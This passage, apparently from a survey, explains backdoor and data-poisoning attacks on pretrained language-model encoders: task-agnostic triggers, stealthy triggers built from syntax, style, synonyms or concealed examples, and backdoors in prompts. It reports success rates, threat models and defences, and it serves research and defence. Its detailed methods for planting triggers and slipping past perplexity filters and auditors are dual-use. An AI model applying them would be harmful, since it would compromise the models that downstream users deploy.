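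Layerwise poisoning partly survived fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.0001, twice the top of the usual range for BERT. On SST-2, with IMDB as the proxy dataset, 51.0% of triggered reviews received the target label, compared with 16.0% for RIPPLe, 14.4% for the naive attack and 8.9% for a clean model. In a layer-by-layer comparison of clean and triggered texts, the early layers' summaries differed only in the model with layerwise poisoning. Fine-tuning weakened that model's backdoor only in the upper layers.

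Li and colleagues ran RIPPLe without embedding surgery, so their comparison leaves out Kurita and colleagues' full method. Their own attack was also weak on long texts. With a single trigger in IMDB reviews, which average about 230 words, it succeeded 44.0% of the time when the model was poisoned with IMDB data and 15.0% when it was poisoned with SST-2 data.

On Enron spam, the layerwise attack had a success rate of 48.4% with a single-token trigger and 72.4% with a pair of tokens that work only together. F1 stayed above 98 even with a proxy dataset, but the success rates then fell to 2.4% and 32.2%. These results also cast doubt on whether the earlier spam findings generalize. Kurita and colleagues couldn't train a spam filter at learning rates above 0.00002, but Li and colleagues used 0.00005 without trouble, and in their experiments the naive attack left F1 at 98.2 instead of ruining it.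 The naive attack's damage to clean performance evidently depends on how the attacker and the victim train.

### Backdoors for any task

A backdoor built for sentiment classification may be useless if the victim trains the encoder as a spam filter. A task-agnostic backdoor avoids this problem by not using labels. BERT puts a special token at the start of each text, and the victim's classification layer normally receives only the final output vector for that token. An attacker who controls this vector controls the prediction, whatever the labels are.

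Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) called their version a neuron-level backdoor attack, or NeuBA, in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*. They continued BERT's ordinary pretraining on books and added a second loss that pushes the output vector towards a fixed target whenever a text contains a trigger, regardless of the other words. They planted six triggers, all rare symbols, with target vectors far apart.

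After fine-tuning on sentiment, toxicity and spam data, attack success rates for BERT ranged from 91.9% to 100%, and clean scores stayed within half a point of an untampered model's. For RoBERTa, a similar encoder, success rates were at least 96.7%. These figures cover only the best of the six triggers for each label. Success also varied widely between training runs, with an average of 93% and a standard deviation of almost 14 points for negative sentiment. If a trigger appeared in the victim's data, fine-tuning broke its link to the vector, and average success on Enron dropped below 20%.

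Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, used two copies of BERT. They froze one as a reference and trained the other to match it on clean text, but to produce a chosen vector for the special token when a trigger was present. They also trained it to match the reference on the remaining tokens of triggered texts, so that little else would change. They uploaded a backdoored model to the model-sharing site Hugging Face and reported it to the site, which confirmed the threat.

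Shen, Ji and colleagues measured how many times a trigger must appear in a text to change the label. In IMDB reviews, their triggers needed 1.5 insertions on average and RIPPLES needed 4.0. In Enron emails, the figures were 5.0 and 9.3, but the RIPPLES models had been prepared for sentiment, which put them at a disadvantage on spam. They also tested the model that NeuBA's makers had published, inserting each of its six triggers once. One trigger succeeded 98.7% of the time, but the average was only 31.0%, compared with 78.3% for their own triggers. An attacker with NeuBA may well have one excellent trigger and several poor ones, and can't tell in advance which one will work.

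*BadPre* (2021) has a cruder aim, which is to cause a large drop in performance on triggered inputs. BERT's pretraining consists largely of guessing hidden words, and this attack trains the model to give random answers when a trigger is present. The attack used one poisoned encoder against ten tasks, including question answering and finding names in text. *UOR* (2023), a paper on universal backdoors, distinguishes such disruption from a backdoor that produces a chosen label. The distinction is fair, but *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), a defence paper, used BadPre's published encoder for targeted attacks by trying its triggers until one reliably produced the desired label.

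UOR describes NeuBA and the method of Shen, Ji and colleagues as the only earlier task-agnostic attacks that transfer widely, and notes that both use hand-picked target vectors.

### Which label does a trigger produce?

A fixed vector has no label until the victim trains a classifying layer, which starts from random weights. Suppose a spam filter's layer multiplies the encoder's vector by its weights, adds a constant called the bias, and labels the email "not spam" if the result is above zero. For simplicity, let the vector have two numbers, with (1, −1) as the trigger's vector.

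One victim's training ends with weights (0.9, 0.4) and a bias of 0.1. The trigger scores 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.6, so the filter lets the email through. Another victim trains on the same emails from a different random start and ends with weights (0.3, 0.8) and the same bias. The same trigger scores 0.3 − 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.4, so the filter blocks the email. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found in practice that the same trigger led to different labels with different random starts.

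The attacker can plant a second trigger with the opposite vector, (−1, 1). It scores −0.4 with the first victim and 0.6 with the second, so the spammer has a working trigger in both cases. Shen, Ji and colleagues chose opposite vectors for this reason. Opposite vectors don't always cover both labels, however. If the first victim's bias were 0.7, the two triggers would score 1.2 and 0.2, and neither would produce "spam".

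An attacker needs more triggers to reach more labels. Shen, Ji and colleagues divided the vector into three blocks and filled each with 1 or −1, which gives eight triggers spread evenly through the space of possible outputs. On a news dataset with four topics, these triggers reached 95% of the labels on average over ten repetitions. Nine triggers whose vectors change gradually from all −1 to all 1 reached only 75%. On a dataset with nine labels, the eight triggers reached 67.8%, and sixteen reached 82%.

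The attacker still has to find out which trigger produces which label. Zhang and colleagues give the finished model each trigger on its own and record the prediction. In the attack by Shen, Ji and colleagues, the attacker queries the victim's online service. A spammer could perhaps send test emails to their own account, but an attacker who can't observe any of the model's decisions would have to guess.

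### Odd behaviour on unrelated tasks

An attacker may target one task while the victim uses the encoder for another. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied the side effects in *The Ripple Effect* and called them "backdoor complications". They taught BERT to label film reviews as negative whenever the first word was "Trump". They then used the encoder to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, such as companies, films and plants. The resulting classifier assigned 6% of normal entries to "animal", but 99.88% of entries with the trigger.

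The classifying layer for the new task was not trained on the trigger, and the unusual vector that the trigger produces happens to fall within some category's region. The category sometimes looked sensible. An encoder with "sports" as its target label sent nearly all triggered entries to "athlete", but a target label of "science and technology" again led to "animal". The effect was very weak in some encoders. When the researchers taught BART, another pretrained model, to label triggered reviews as positive, the trigger changed the distribution of encyclopedia categories only slightly.

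Such behaviour could expose an attack, because a user would notice if every article about a president were classified as an animal. But the user would see this only if the trigger appeared in ordinary text, as names do, and the meaningless strings that Kurita and colleagues used almost never would. The experiment also made this behaviour unusually likely, because the users trained only the classifying layer and left the encoder frozen. Full fine-tuning might weaken the effect, as it can weaken the intended backdoor.

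Attackers can suppress the complications during poisoning. Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained the backdoor alongside four other classification tasks, in which they inserted the trigger but kept the correct labels. This teaches the encoder to ignore the trigger outside the target task. They measured the effect with the KL divergence between the label distributions on clean and triggered texts, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. In a product classification task that the attacker had not trained on, the divergence for BERT fell from 0.96 to 0.001. The backdoor still succeeded more than 99% of the time on the target task.

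The suppression needed more poisoned examples. The success rate was about 50% when 3% of the examples were poisoned and 99% when 5% were. An attacker who runs the training can choose any poisoning rate. When the researchers trained new classifying layers for a related sentiment task, the backdoor succeeded between 62% and 96% of the time, depending on the model and target label.

*Backdoor Complications* (2026) extended the work to attacks on several tasks at once, using three pretrained models and 15 datasets. Triggered texts again collapsed into arbitrary classes. Its attack, CSBA, also trains on unrelated tasks, which suppresses this collapse even on unseen tasks and barely lowers the attack's success on the intended ones. Users therefore can't rely on such side effects to detect a careful attacker's backdoor.

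### The threat model

The attacks in this section share a way in, the published weights, but differ in how much the attacker must know.

| | Backdoor for a known task | Task-agnostic backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker controls | The encoder's weights until publication | The encoder's weights until publication |
| What the attacker knows | The kind of task and its labels, with the victim's data or a similar dataset, but not the training settings | Nothing about the task; for a chosen label, the attacker must later query the finished model |
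| What the victim does afterwards | Fine-tunes on clean data and deploys the model | Adds a classifying layer for any task, fine-tunes on clean data and deploys the model |
| Where a defender could look | The weights, and the model's response to rare words | The weights, the output vectors of triggered texts, and queries that test triggers |

Searching the fine-tuning data won't reveal the backdoor, because the victim's dataset is clean. The best evidence is in the weights. If the attacker offers a supposed copy of a well-known encoder, its checksum, a short code computed from the whole file, will differ from the original's. Comparing the weights directly would show a single changed embedding in Yang and colleagues' attack. Neither check works if the attacker is the original publisher, for example of a new encoder for a specialised field.

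The defender then has to test the model's behaviour. Kurita and colleagues proposed trying every word in the vocabulary as a possible trigger. This suits single rare words much better than the trigger pairs used by Li and colleagues. A victim who fine-tunes with a higher learning rate may weaken the backdoor, but one who freezes the encoder or adapts it with a prompt may leave the attacker's weights unchanged.

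## How are triggers made hard to notice?

The meaningless strings that Kurita and colleagues used as triggers work well because they almost never occur in normal text, but they look wrong for the same reason. Whether anyone notices depends on who or what examines the text. A moderator may read the triggered input, or a filter may scan it for odd words or characters before it reaches the model. If the attacker poisoned a dataset, an auditor may read the training examples along with their labels.

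A trigger that escapes one kind of check may be caught by another. A moderator can't see an invisible character, but a program that lists the characters in a text will find it. A fluent sentence gets past a filter for odd words, but an auditor will be suspicious if it appears in fifty negative reviews labelled positive. *Mitigating Backdoor Threats to Large Language Models* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2024) accordingly separates fixed triggers from stealthier ones that vary with the text.

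### Characters, words and sentences

BadNL tests triggers of three sizes, each in a plain version and in versions meant to preserve the text's meaning. Its example is a review of a film that "manages to be original" although it "rips off many of its ideas".

| Trigger | Plain version | Version meant to preserve meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Character | "ideas" becomes "ideal" | "ideas" contains an invisible character |
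| Word | "ideas" becomes "first" | "ideas" becomes "notions" or "concepts" |
| Sentence | "practice makes perfect" replaces "ideas" | "manages" becomes "will have been managing" |

An invisible character works as a trigger because the model treats the word containing it as unknown and learns to link unknown words with the target label. Cheng and colleagues point out that a spelling checker can catch such words before they reach the model.

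To get "notions", the attacker picks a hidden trigger word, such as "first", and asks a language model for a word that fits the gap. The attacker then mixes the two words' embeddings:

$$e = \lambda\, e_{\text{fitting}} + (1-\lambda)\, e_{\text{trigger}}$$

The trigger can be replaced with a real word whose embedding is close to a mixture of two embeddings, the trigger's and that of a word that fits the text. A higher λ, the weight on the fitting word, gives a replacement that fits better but has less in common with the trigger. On IMDB reviews, the attack success rate was almost 100% with λ at 0.25 and 50.3% with λ at 1. With λ at 0.5, it was about 95% when the replacement was at the start or end of the text.

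Attacks that used a change of tense as the trigger succeeded at least 97% of the time when the tense was as rare as "will have been managing". With the present perfect ("has managed"), both success and clean accuracy fell by about 10% on IMDB, where 44% of reviews already contain that tense. Success fell by only 0.5% on SST-5, a set of film review sentences with five labels, where 5.3% of the sentences contain it.

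In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues added a poisoned copy of every training example, so half the data was poisoned. They also looked for the lowest poisoning rate that works on SST-5. The plain triggers reached 100% attack success with 2% of the data poisoned. To reach 90% success, invisible characters needed 3% poisoning, tense changes 4% and blended words 6%.

Chen and colleagues also had ten online workers compare 700 pairs of original and triggered texts and score how similar they were in meaning. The less noticeable versions scored higher than the plain ones, by 82% for character triggers, 216% for word triggers and 167% for sentence triggers. Invisible characters scored best, although character triggers ranked lowest on an automatic measure of similarity. The workers saw both texts and judged only their meaning, so their scores are weak evidence of whether a moderator who sees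 only the altered text would notice the trigger.

### False activation and word combinations

A trigger sentence made of ordinary words may also appear by accident. Yang, Lin and colleagues trained BERT on IMDB reviews with a 14-word trigger about watching the film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend (*Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, 2021). They then inserted parts of that sentence into other reviews and measured how often the model gave the target label.

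| Inserted text | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trigger sentence | 6.2% | 96.0% |
| "I have watched this movie with my friends" | 6.9% | 94.4% |
| "I have watched this movie last weekend" | 6.7% | 92.7% |
| "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema" | 5.8% | 39.6% |

Real reviewers write sentences like the trigger sentences, and their complaints could expose the backdoor. Yang and colleagues traced the problem to attention, the weights that set how much each word contributes to the model's summary of the text. The backdoored model gave nearly all its attention to the trigger words, and even part of a trigger sentence received a large share.

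One proposed measure of accidental triggering is the false triggered rate, the average rate at which phrases taken from the trigger that people might plausibly write cause a wrong label. It doesn't measure how often such phrases appear. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured the overall frequency of accidental triggering, using 5,000 ordinary requests to backdoored language models. One-word triggers activated on about 1% of the requests and two-word triggers on 0.2% to 0.3%, which would mean 2,000 to 3,000 accidental activations per million requests.

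Yang and colleagues also propose a detection success rate, which measures how often a filter finds the trigger. The filter uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. A perplexity of 100 means that, on average, the model predicted each word no better than if it were choosing among 100 equally likely ones. The filter deletes each word in turn and flags the words whose removal leaves the lowest perplexity. Detection succeeds if the flagged words include the trigger.

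For a simple language model that predicts each word from the one before it, they proved that

$$\mathrm{PPL}(\hat{T}) \le C \left[\frac{f(w_j)}{p(w_{j-1},\, w_{j+1})}\right]^{\frac{1}{m-1}} \mathrm{PPL}(T)^{\frac{m}{m-1}}$$

T is a text of m words, and T̂ is the same text without the word w_j. The frequency of that word in the model's training data is f, the frequency of its two neighbours as a pair is p, and C is almost 1. If the word is a rare string, f is tiny, but its neighbours usually form a normal pair because they were adjacent before the attacker inserted it. The bound is then low, so deleting the string greatly reduces the text's perplexity. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it can't show that deleting an ordinary word has little effect. In a test on IMDB, however, deleting the rare trigger always gave a perplexity in the lowest 10% for that review.

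Yang and colleagues' own attack uses several ordinary words that activate the backdoor only when all of them are present. If the words are "friends", "cinema" and "weekend", the attacker can write any natural sentence that contains all three. The attacker also trains the model on correctly labeled texts with one of the words missing. These texts must come from every class, or the incomplete combination would itself become a trigger. The method lowered false activation and detection while keeping a comparable success rate, but the attacker needs these extra examples and must be able to change the model's embeddings.

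### Synonyms

An attacker can avoid adding words by replacing existing ones with synonyms. "The film is dull" could become "the movie is tedious", which would look normal to anyone who hasn't seen the original. But different texts contain different words to replace, so the model has no single trigger word to learn. Simple synonym replacement succeeds only about 59% of the time, according to *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023).

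*Turn the Combination Lock* (2021) reported nearly 100% success with learned synonym replacements. *Backdoor Learning for NLP* (2023) explains that the attacker trains the program that chooses the synonyms together with the victim model, adjusting the choices until the combination reliably produces the target label. This requires control of the training, so an attacker who can only add examples to someone else's dataset can't use the method in this form.

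### Sentence structure

*Hidden Killer* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses the grammar of a sentence as the trigger. For example, it changes "You get very excited every time you watch a tennis match" to "When you watch the tennis game, you're very excited". The model learns to respond to an opening subordinate clause followed by a comma, a subject and a verb, whatever the words are.

The researchers first analysed the grammar of the training sentences. They chose the rarest of twenty structures that a paraphrasing program could produce, which made up 0.01% of the sentences in SST-2. The program then rewrote a random sample of sentences in this structure. The researchers discarded results with repeated words or very high perplexity and gave the rest the target label. The attack succeeded 96.9% of the time with the rarest structure, compared with 88.9% for one that made up 32% of the sentences.

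The attack succeeded between 98.2% and 99.9% of the time on sentiment, offensive language and news topics when the victim used the backdoored BERT model as delivered. When the victim first fine-tuned the model on clean data, the attack succeeded 91.5% of the time on sentiment and at least 99% on the other two tasks. However, Qi and colleagues poisoned 20% of the training examples in the first case and 30% in the second, while Dai and Chen's longest trigger sentence reached 95% success with only 1% poisoned, although on a different model and dataset. Qi and colleagues chose their rates to maximise success, so the attack may also work at lower ones. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) still uses the same structure to test a defence, and poisons 10% of the examples outside the target class.

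Qi and colleagues tested whether people notice triggers by mixing 40 triggered sentences with 160 normal ones and asking annotators which ones a machine had altered. The annotators' F1 score was 86.8 when the trigger was an inserted sentence, 72.5 when it was inserted words, and 9.9 when it was a change in sentence structure. Deleting odd words from the input also barely weakens the structural trigger.

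A program can detect rewritten sentences much better than people can if it has examples to learn from. In another experiment, a classifier attached to BERT learned to separate them from normal sentences with 96.6% accuracy. An auditor could also look for poisoning by counting sentence structures. SST-2 has 6,920 training sentences, so 20% poisoning would add nearly 1,400 sentences with a structure that previously appeared about once.

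*Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) combines this structure with the subjunctive mood, as in "if the film were shorter".

### Style and text written by a language model

With a style trigger, the attacker rewrites the whole text in a style such as verse or biblical prose. "The plot makes no sense" might become "Lo, the tale is without sense". *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) reports a success rate above 90% for such attacks. Cheng and colleagues describe a survey in which 180 people rated these texts as more fluent and closer to the original meaning than texts with inserted trigger words. But fluent text can still look out of place, and a moderator would probably notice biblical prose among reviews of kitchen equipment.

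A language model can also write a different trigger for every text. In *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021), the model continues each text with a new sentence, and any sentence it writes can activate the backdoor. For example, a complaint about a slow thriller might end with "I expected more from this director". An auditor won't find the same sentence repeated across texts, but users who write with the same language model might activate the backdoor by accident.

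*Backdoor Attacks with Input-unique Triggers in NLP* (2023) measured how closely triggered SST-2 sentences matched the originals in meaning, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Its triggers scored 0.79, compared with 0.72 for triggers that change sentence structure and 0.68 for triggers that use learned synonyms. The input-unique triggers sometimes succeeded slightly less often than other attacks. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) likewise finds that attacks using language models to change a sentence's structure or style are stealthier but less effective than attacks using trigger words.

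Other attackers paraphrase the entire text with a language model, or by machine-translating it into another language and back. In prompt-based systems, the prompt itself can be the trigger, which leaves the user's text unchanged.

### When a paraphrase changes the meaning

As Shen and colleagues warned, a paraphrase can change a text's meaning and so make the target label correct. One example in Hidden Killer changes the meaning by replacing "interesting and fun" with "interesting and funny".

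Suppose an attacker paraphrases 100 negative reviews and 20 of them now sound positive. The backdoored model labels 95 of the 100 as positive. A clean model labels 25 as positive, which are the 20 that now sound positive and five ordinary mistakes. The attack success rate is 95%, but the backdoor accounts for only 70 percentage points of it.

Changing a sentence's structure can lead even a clean model to give the target label, and how much this matters depends on the task. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, a clean BERT model gave the target label to about a quarter of the restructured film review sentences, but to only 3.8% of the offensive language examples and 6.0% of the news examples. A clean LSTM gave it to 47.6% of the film review sentences. Poisoned models gave it at least 94% of the time, so the structure does work as a trigger.

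The style results are harder to explain. On news topics, clean models gave the target label to 80% to 87% of the rewritten texts, even though changing a text's style does not change its topic. Shen and colleagues' other explanation is that the rewritten texts are unlike the training data. A perplexity test supported this for 21.1% of the SST-2 sentences rewritten as poetry, which leaves most of the effect unexplained.

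### Correct labels and concealed triggers

An auditor may notice that the labels are wrong even if the trigger looks natural. In a clean-label attack, the spammer would add the trigger phrase only to legitimate emails, which are already correctly labelled "not spam". But the filter can recognise these emails from their other words, so it is less likely to learn the phrase. Some attackers therefore alter the other words to make them less predictive of the label, so that the model relies more on the trigger.

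Cheng and colleagues list success rates of 62.8% and 90.4% for two clean-label attacks. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, Lyu (2025) strengthened clean-label attacks at almost every poisoning rate by adding a training loss that draws the model's attention to the trigger. Only attackers who run the training can add this loss, and they may not have to show anyone the data.

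Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, went further and removed the trigger from the poisoned examples. They wanted a sentiment model to label any sentence containing "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive, without ever mentioning the film in the poisoned data. The attacker has to choose the examples D_poison that minimise

$$L_{\text{adv}}\Big(D_{\text{adv}};\; \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}(D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_{\text{poison}};\, \theta)\Big)$$

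In the inner part, the victim trains on the clean and poisoned examples together. D_adv contains negative sentences that name the film, and L_adv is small when the trained model labels them positive. Attackers who poison an encoder face a similar nested problem, but they choose weights instead of examples. Wallace and colleagues also simplify the nested problem by looking only one training step ahead.

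The attacker starts with a negative sentence that names a film and labels the sentence positive. The attacker then uses a gradient to estimate how replacing each word would affect the model's answers about the film after a training step, and replaces words until no part of the film's title is left. One resulting sentence was "J flows brilliant is great".

With 50 such examples among about 67,000 (0.07%), the model labelled 49% of negative sentences about the film as positive. With 50 examples that named the film, the figure was 100%. Accuracy on other text fell by at most 0.1 percentage points.

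The concealed examples don't contain the film's title, so searching the data for it would find none of them. An auditor who read one would probably notice that it is nonsense, but odd sentences are common in film reviews. When Wallace and colleagues ranked the data by perplexity, the 622 sentences with the highest perplexity, about 9% of those ranked, included only 18 of the 50 poisoned ones. The triggered inputs look normal because ordinary users write the film's title themselves.

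### Comparing claims of stealth

Cheng and colleagues compare attacks on BERT using SST-2 and a stated poisoning rate of 10%. They measure how much each trigger changes a text's perplexity and number of grammatical errors, and score how similar its meaning is to the original from 0 to 100. Some triggers replace letters with lookalike symbols.

| Trigger | Success rate | Change in perplexity | Change in grammar errors | Similarity |
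|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 100% | +351 | +0.71 | 93.2 |
| Inserted sentence | 99.7% | −142 | +0.04 | 83.8 |
| Word combination | 100% | −25 | +0.85 | 71.9 |
| Learned synonyms | 100% | +2,066 | −1.52 | 50.0 |
| Sentence structure | 91.5% | −167 | +0.71 | 66.5 |
| Style | 91.5% | +229 | +1.15 | 59.4 |
| Different trigger for each text | 93.8% | −299 | +0.46 | 79.2 |
| Lookalike characters | 94.0% | −832 | +0.40 | 84.5 |

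Learned synonyms score worst on perplexity and similarity, although *Turn the Combination Lock* calls them highly invisible even to human inspectors. A filter that checks perplexity should find them easily. Rare words score highest on similarity because a short meaningless string hardly changes a text's meaning, but the string may still be easy to see. A claim of stealth therefore needs more than one measure to support it.

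The perplexity figures may be unreliable. Cheng and colleagues write that changing sentence structure raises perplexity, but their table shows it falling. Qi and colleagues also found that it fell, from 224 for normal sentences to 187. They found that inserting sentences raised perplexity to 249, whereas Cheng and colleagues report a fall. The drop of 832 for lookalike characters is possible only if the original texts had an average perplexity above 832, almost four times the average Qi and colleagues measured. A few very odd sentences can distort such an average.

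The success rates may not be comparable either. The rates for sentence-structure and inserted-sentence triggers match Hidden Killer's results with fine-tuning to two decimal places, so Cheng and colleagues probably copied them. If so, the rate for sentence structure comes from 30% poisoning.

### The threat model

Attackers who poison a dataset have to hide both the poisoned examples and the inputs that later trigger the backdoor. Attackers who deliver a finished model don't have to disguise the poisoned examples, because they can keep the training data to themselves.

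| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the attacker knows | What the victim does afterwards | Where a defender could look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled examples | Some training texts and their labels | The task and what is rare in its texts | Trains on the data and deploys the model | Wrong labels, and words or structures that are unusually common |
| Clean-label examples | Some training texts, but not their labels | The task and which texts have the target label | Trains on the data and deploys the model | Phrases or structures concentrated in one class |
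| Concealed examples | A few training texts and their labels | Similar data and the probable type of model, but not its weights | Trains on the data and deploys the model | Nonsensical training texts, and suspicious predictions about one name or phrase |
| Learned synonyms or word combinations | The data and the training | The whole model | Deploys the finished model, perhaps after fine-tuning | The inputs and the model itself |

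## What changes when a model is adapted with prompts?

In most attacks on encoders, the victim adds a new classification layer and fine-tunes the model on thousands of labelled texts. Prompt-based learning can work with a few dozen because it turns classification into predicting a hidden word, which encoders such as BERT already learn to do in pretraining. An attacker can put a backdoor in the encoder, in a prompt learned through training, or in the wording of a written prompt.

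### From a blank to a label

A developer building a spam filter writes a template, which combines each email with a prompt and a blank, such as "[email] This message is ___". The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. The developer also needs a verbalizer, a list of the words that count towards each label. For example, "junk" and "rubbish" could stand for "spam", and "fine" and "important" for "not spam".

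Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Arising from Contrast*, write the probability of label y as

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{w \in V_y} \mathrm{softmax}(E_w \cdot h)$$

V_y is the set of words for label y, h is the model's output vector at the blank, and E_w is the embedding of the word w. The inner product is larger when w fits the blank better, and the softmax turns the scores of all words in the vocabulary into probabilities that add up to 1.

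Suppose the model gives "junk" a probability of 0.30, "rubbish" 0.10, "fine" 0.15 and "important" 0.05. The other 0.40 goes to words outside the verbalizer, which don't affect the scores. "Spam" then scores 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 and "not spam" scores 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, so the filter blocks the email. All these probabilities depend on h, so an attacker who controls that vector controls the label.

A written prompt is readable text, but a learned prompt, also called a soft or continuous prompt, is a sequence of vectors that training adjusts directly. Some methods instead search for real words that work well as a prompt.

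*PPT* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes training only the prompt, with the model's weights frozen, from training the prompt and the model together. A prompt of 20 vectors for the base version of BERT has 15,360 numbers, about 0.01% as many as the model has. But many experiments described as prompt-based update all the weights.

### Fewer updates and fewer examples

If the victim trains only a prompt, the weights that hold an encoder's backdoor don't change. Even if the victim trains every weight, they may change little. In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) updated all of RoBERTa-large, but for most tasks they used only 16 examples per class and trained for ten epochs. With two classes, that is at most 320 updates, compared with about 6,000 in ordinary fine-tuning on SST-2.

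Scarce data can't be the whole explanation, though. The backdoor that Xu and colleagues planted was still highly effective when the victim had 128 examples per class. In *NOTABLE*, Mei, Li and colleagues (2023) built one that survived training on up to 10,000 examples.

Small datasets also make a backdoor harder to detect. If the victim has 32 examples for checking the model, one mistake changes the accuracy by three percentage points, so a two-point drop caused by a backdoor is too small to detect. Accuracy also varies a lot among clean models. On fake news, the clean models of Xu and colleagues averaged 76.8%, with a spread of about seven points. Defences that need clean examples to set a threshold have very few to work with, which is one reason researchers have designed screening methods for few-shot models that work by masking parts of the input.

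### A backdoor in the encoder

NeuBA, the task-agnostic attack by Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, forces the output vector of a special token at the start of the text to a fixed value. A prompt-based classifier takes its answer from the blank instead, so Xu and colleagues moved the attack there. Their version, BToP, adds this loss to ordinary pretraining:

$$L_B = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \lVert F(x, t_i) - v_i \rVert$$

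F(x, t_i) is the output vector at the blank when the text x contains the trigger t_i, v_i is the vector the attacker chose for that trigger, K is the number of triggers, and D is a collection of plain text. The loss is the average distance between the vectors the model produces and those the attacker chose. Xu and colleagues used six rare tokens as triggers, with target vectors that are either opposite or at right angles to each other, and trained for one pass over 30,000 sentences.

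Victims then adapted the encoder to six tasks with clean data, using 16 examples per class, or 64 for fake reviews and fake news. The attack succeeded 98.1% to 100% of the time. On fake reviews, it succeeded 99.7% of the time, and clean accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 85.9% for an untampered encoder.

These success rates use a more generous measure than usual. Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful if any of the six triggers changes a correct prediction, whatever the new label is. Six triggers that each independently changed half the predictions would together score 98%. With two labels and opposite vectors, the attacker probably has a reliable trigger for each label. But the 100% on the four-topic news dataset doesn't show that the attacker can choose the topic.

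BToP's success also depends on the victim's prompt. Mei and colleagues compared BToP with their own attack, NOTABLE, after victims had retrained the models on clean data, using either a prompt written by hand or one found by an automated word search. The table shows attack success rates.

| Task | BToP, written prompt | BToP, searched prompt | NOTABLE, written prompt | NOTABLE, searched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
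| Film reviews (SST-2) | 98.5% | 86.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 80.1% | 15.3% | 91.3% | 92.3% |
| Toxicity (Twitter) | 93.5% | 76.9% | 100% | 99.8% |

NOTABLE ties the trigger to words instead of an arbitrary vector. When the trigger is present, the encoder learns to fill the blank with one of 30 "anchor" words. Five are common choices for a positive label, such as "yes", "good" and "harmless". A search program supplied the other 25, including unexpected ones such as "clarinet" and "parachute". The attack can work if the victim's own label words are close enough in meaning to some of these anchors. On toxicity, it succeeded 70.1% of the time with only the five common words and every time with all 30.

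Mei and colleagues poisoned 10% of two public datasets, Yelp reviews and reading passages, that the victims did not use. With BERT, the attack's success rate on six tasks ranged from 91.3% to 100%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 1.3 points. The paper lists the number of training examples the victims had for five of the tasks, which ranged from 2,490 to 10,000. One of the 100% success rates overstates the effect of the poisoning, because the trigger already misled a clean model 47.3% of the time on that task, which was to judge whether one sentence implies another.

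The paper attributes NOTABLE's advantage to putting the backdoor in the encoder's layers rather than the embeddings. When Mei and colleagues froze the embeddings during poisoning, the attack still succeeded at least 99.5% of the time, but when they froze the encoder's layers, success fell to between 14% and 35%. They describe BToP as a backdoor in the embeddings. However, BToP's loss applies to the encoder's output, so the two attacks may differ more in their targets than in where they put the backdoor. BToP ties its trigger to an arbitrary vector, which has no meaning until the victim's training gives it one, while NOTABLE uses words such as "good", which mean much the same in any prompt.

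In both cases, the attacker publishes an encoder, as in the earlier task-agnostic attacks, and must query the finished model to learn which trigger gives which label. LMSanitator, a later defence, searches for such triggers in the encoder itself. NOTABLE also worked at least 98.5% of the time when victims fine-tuned without a prompt, so avoiding prompts does not protect against it.

### Triggers in encoders that nobody has poisoned

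Xu and colleagues also found phrases that mislead prompt-based models built on untampered encoders. They inserted a candidate phrase into Wikipedia text, hid a nearby word, and adjusted the phrase to minimize the encoder's chance of guessing that word. They needed only the public encoder and 512 texts for each phrase, and never used the victim's model or data.

The resulting phrases look like leftover web page text, including words from video players, share buttons and bits of code. Xu and colleagues suspect that badly cleaned web text in the pretraining data taught the encoder false associations with such words. Sets of three five-token phrases changed 49.9% of correct predictions on average across the six tasks, compared with about 18% for random words. An attack again counted as successful if any phrase in the set worked. The phrases found with RoBERTa also changed about 41% of predictions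 in models built on BERT.

This is an adversarial attack, because nobody changed the model. It also behaves differently from the planted backdoor. More training examples reduced its success, and a version designed for conventional fine-tuning barely outperformed random words. A phrase that reliably misleads a prompt-based filter therefore isn't proof that someone tampered with the encoder.

### A backdoor in the learned prompt

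PPT puts the backdoor in the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Du and colleagues insert a rare trigger word into 10% of the training texts, relabel those texts, and train a soft prompt on the mixture with the usual poisoning objective. This can work because the model's layers combine the prompt's vectors with every word in the text, so the right vectors can change how a frozen model responds to one particular word.

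Du and colleagues tested prompts of 20 vectors with the base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and T5. They used eight full datasets, with between 2,240 and 94,267 training examples, so the results don't cover few-shot learning. The attack succeeded at least 99% of the time in every case. On Enron spam, BERT let through 3.5% of triggered spam with a clean prompt and all of it with the poisoned prompt, while accuracy was 98.7% with either. Kurita and colleagues' full method did much worse on Enron, but their victims fine-tuned the model after receiving it, whereas Du and colleagues' victims use the prompt unchanged.

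Clean accuracy changed little except on two sentence-pair tasks with T5. On one, in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 81.4%, which a careful victim would notice.

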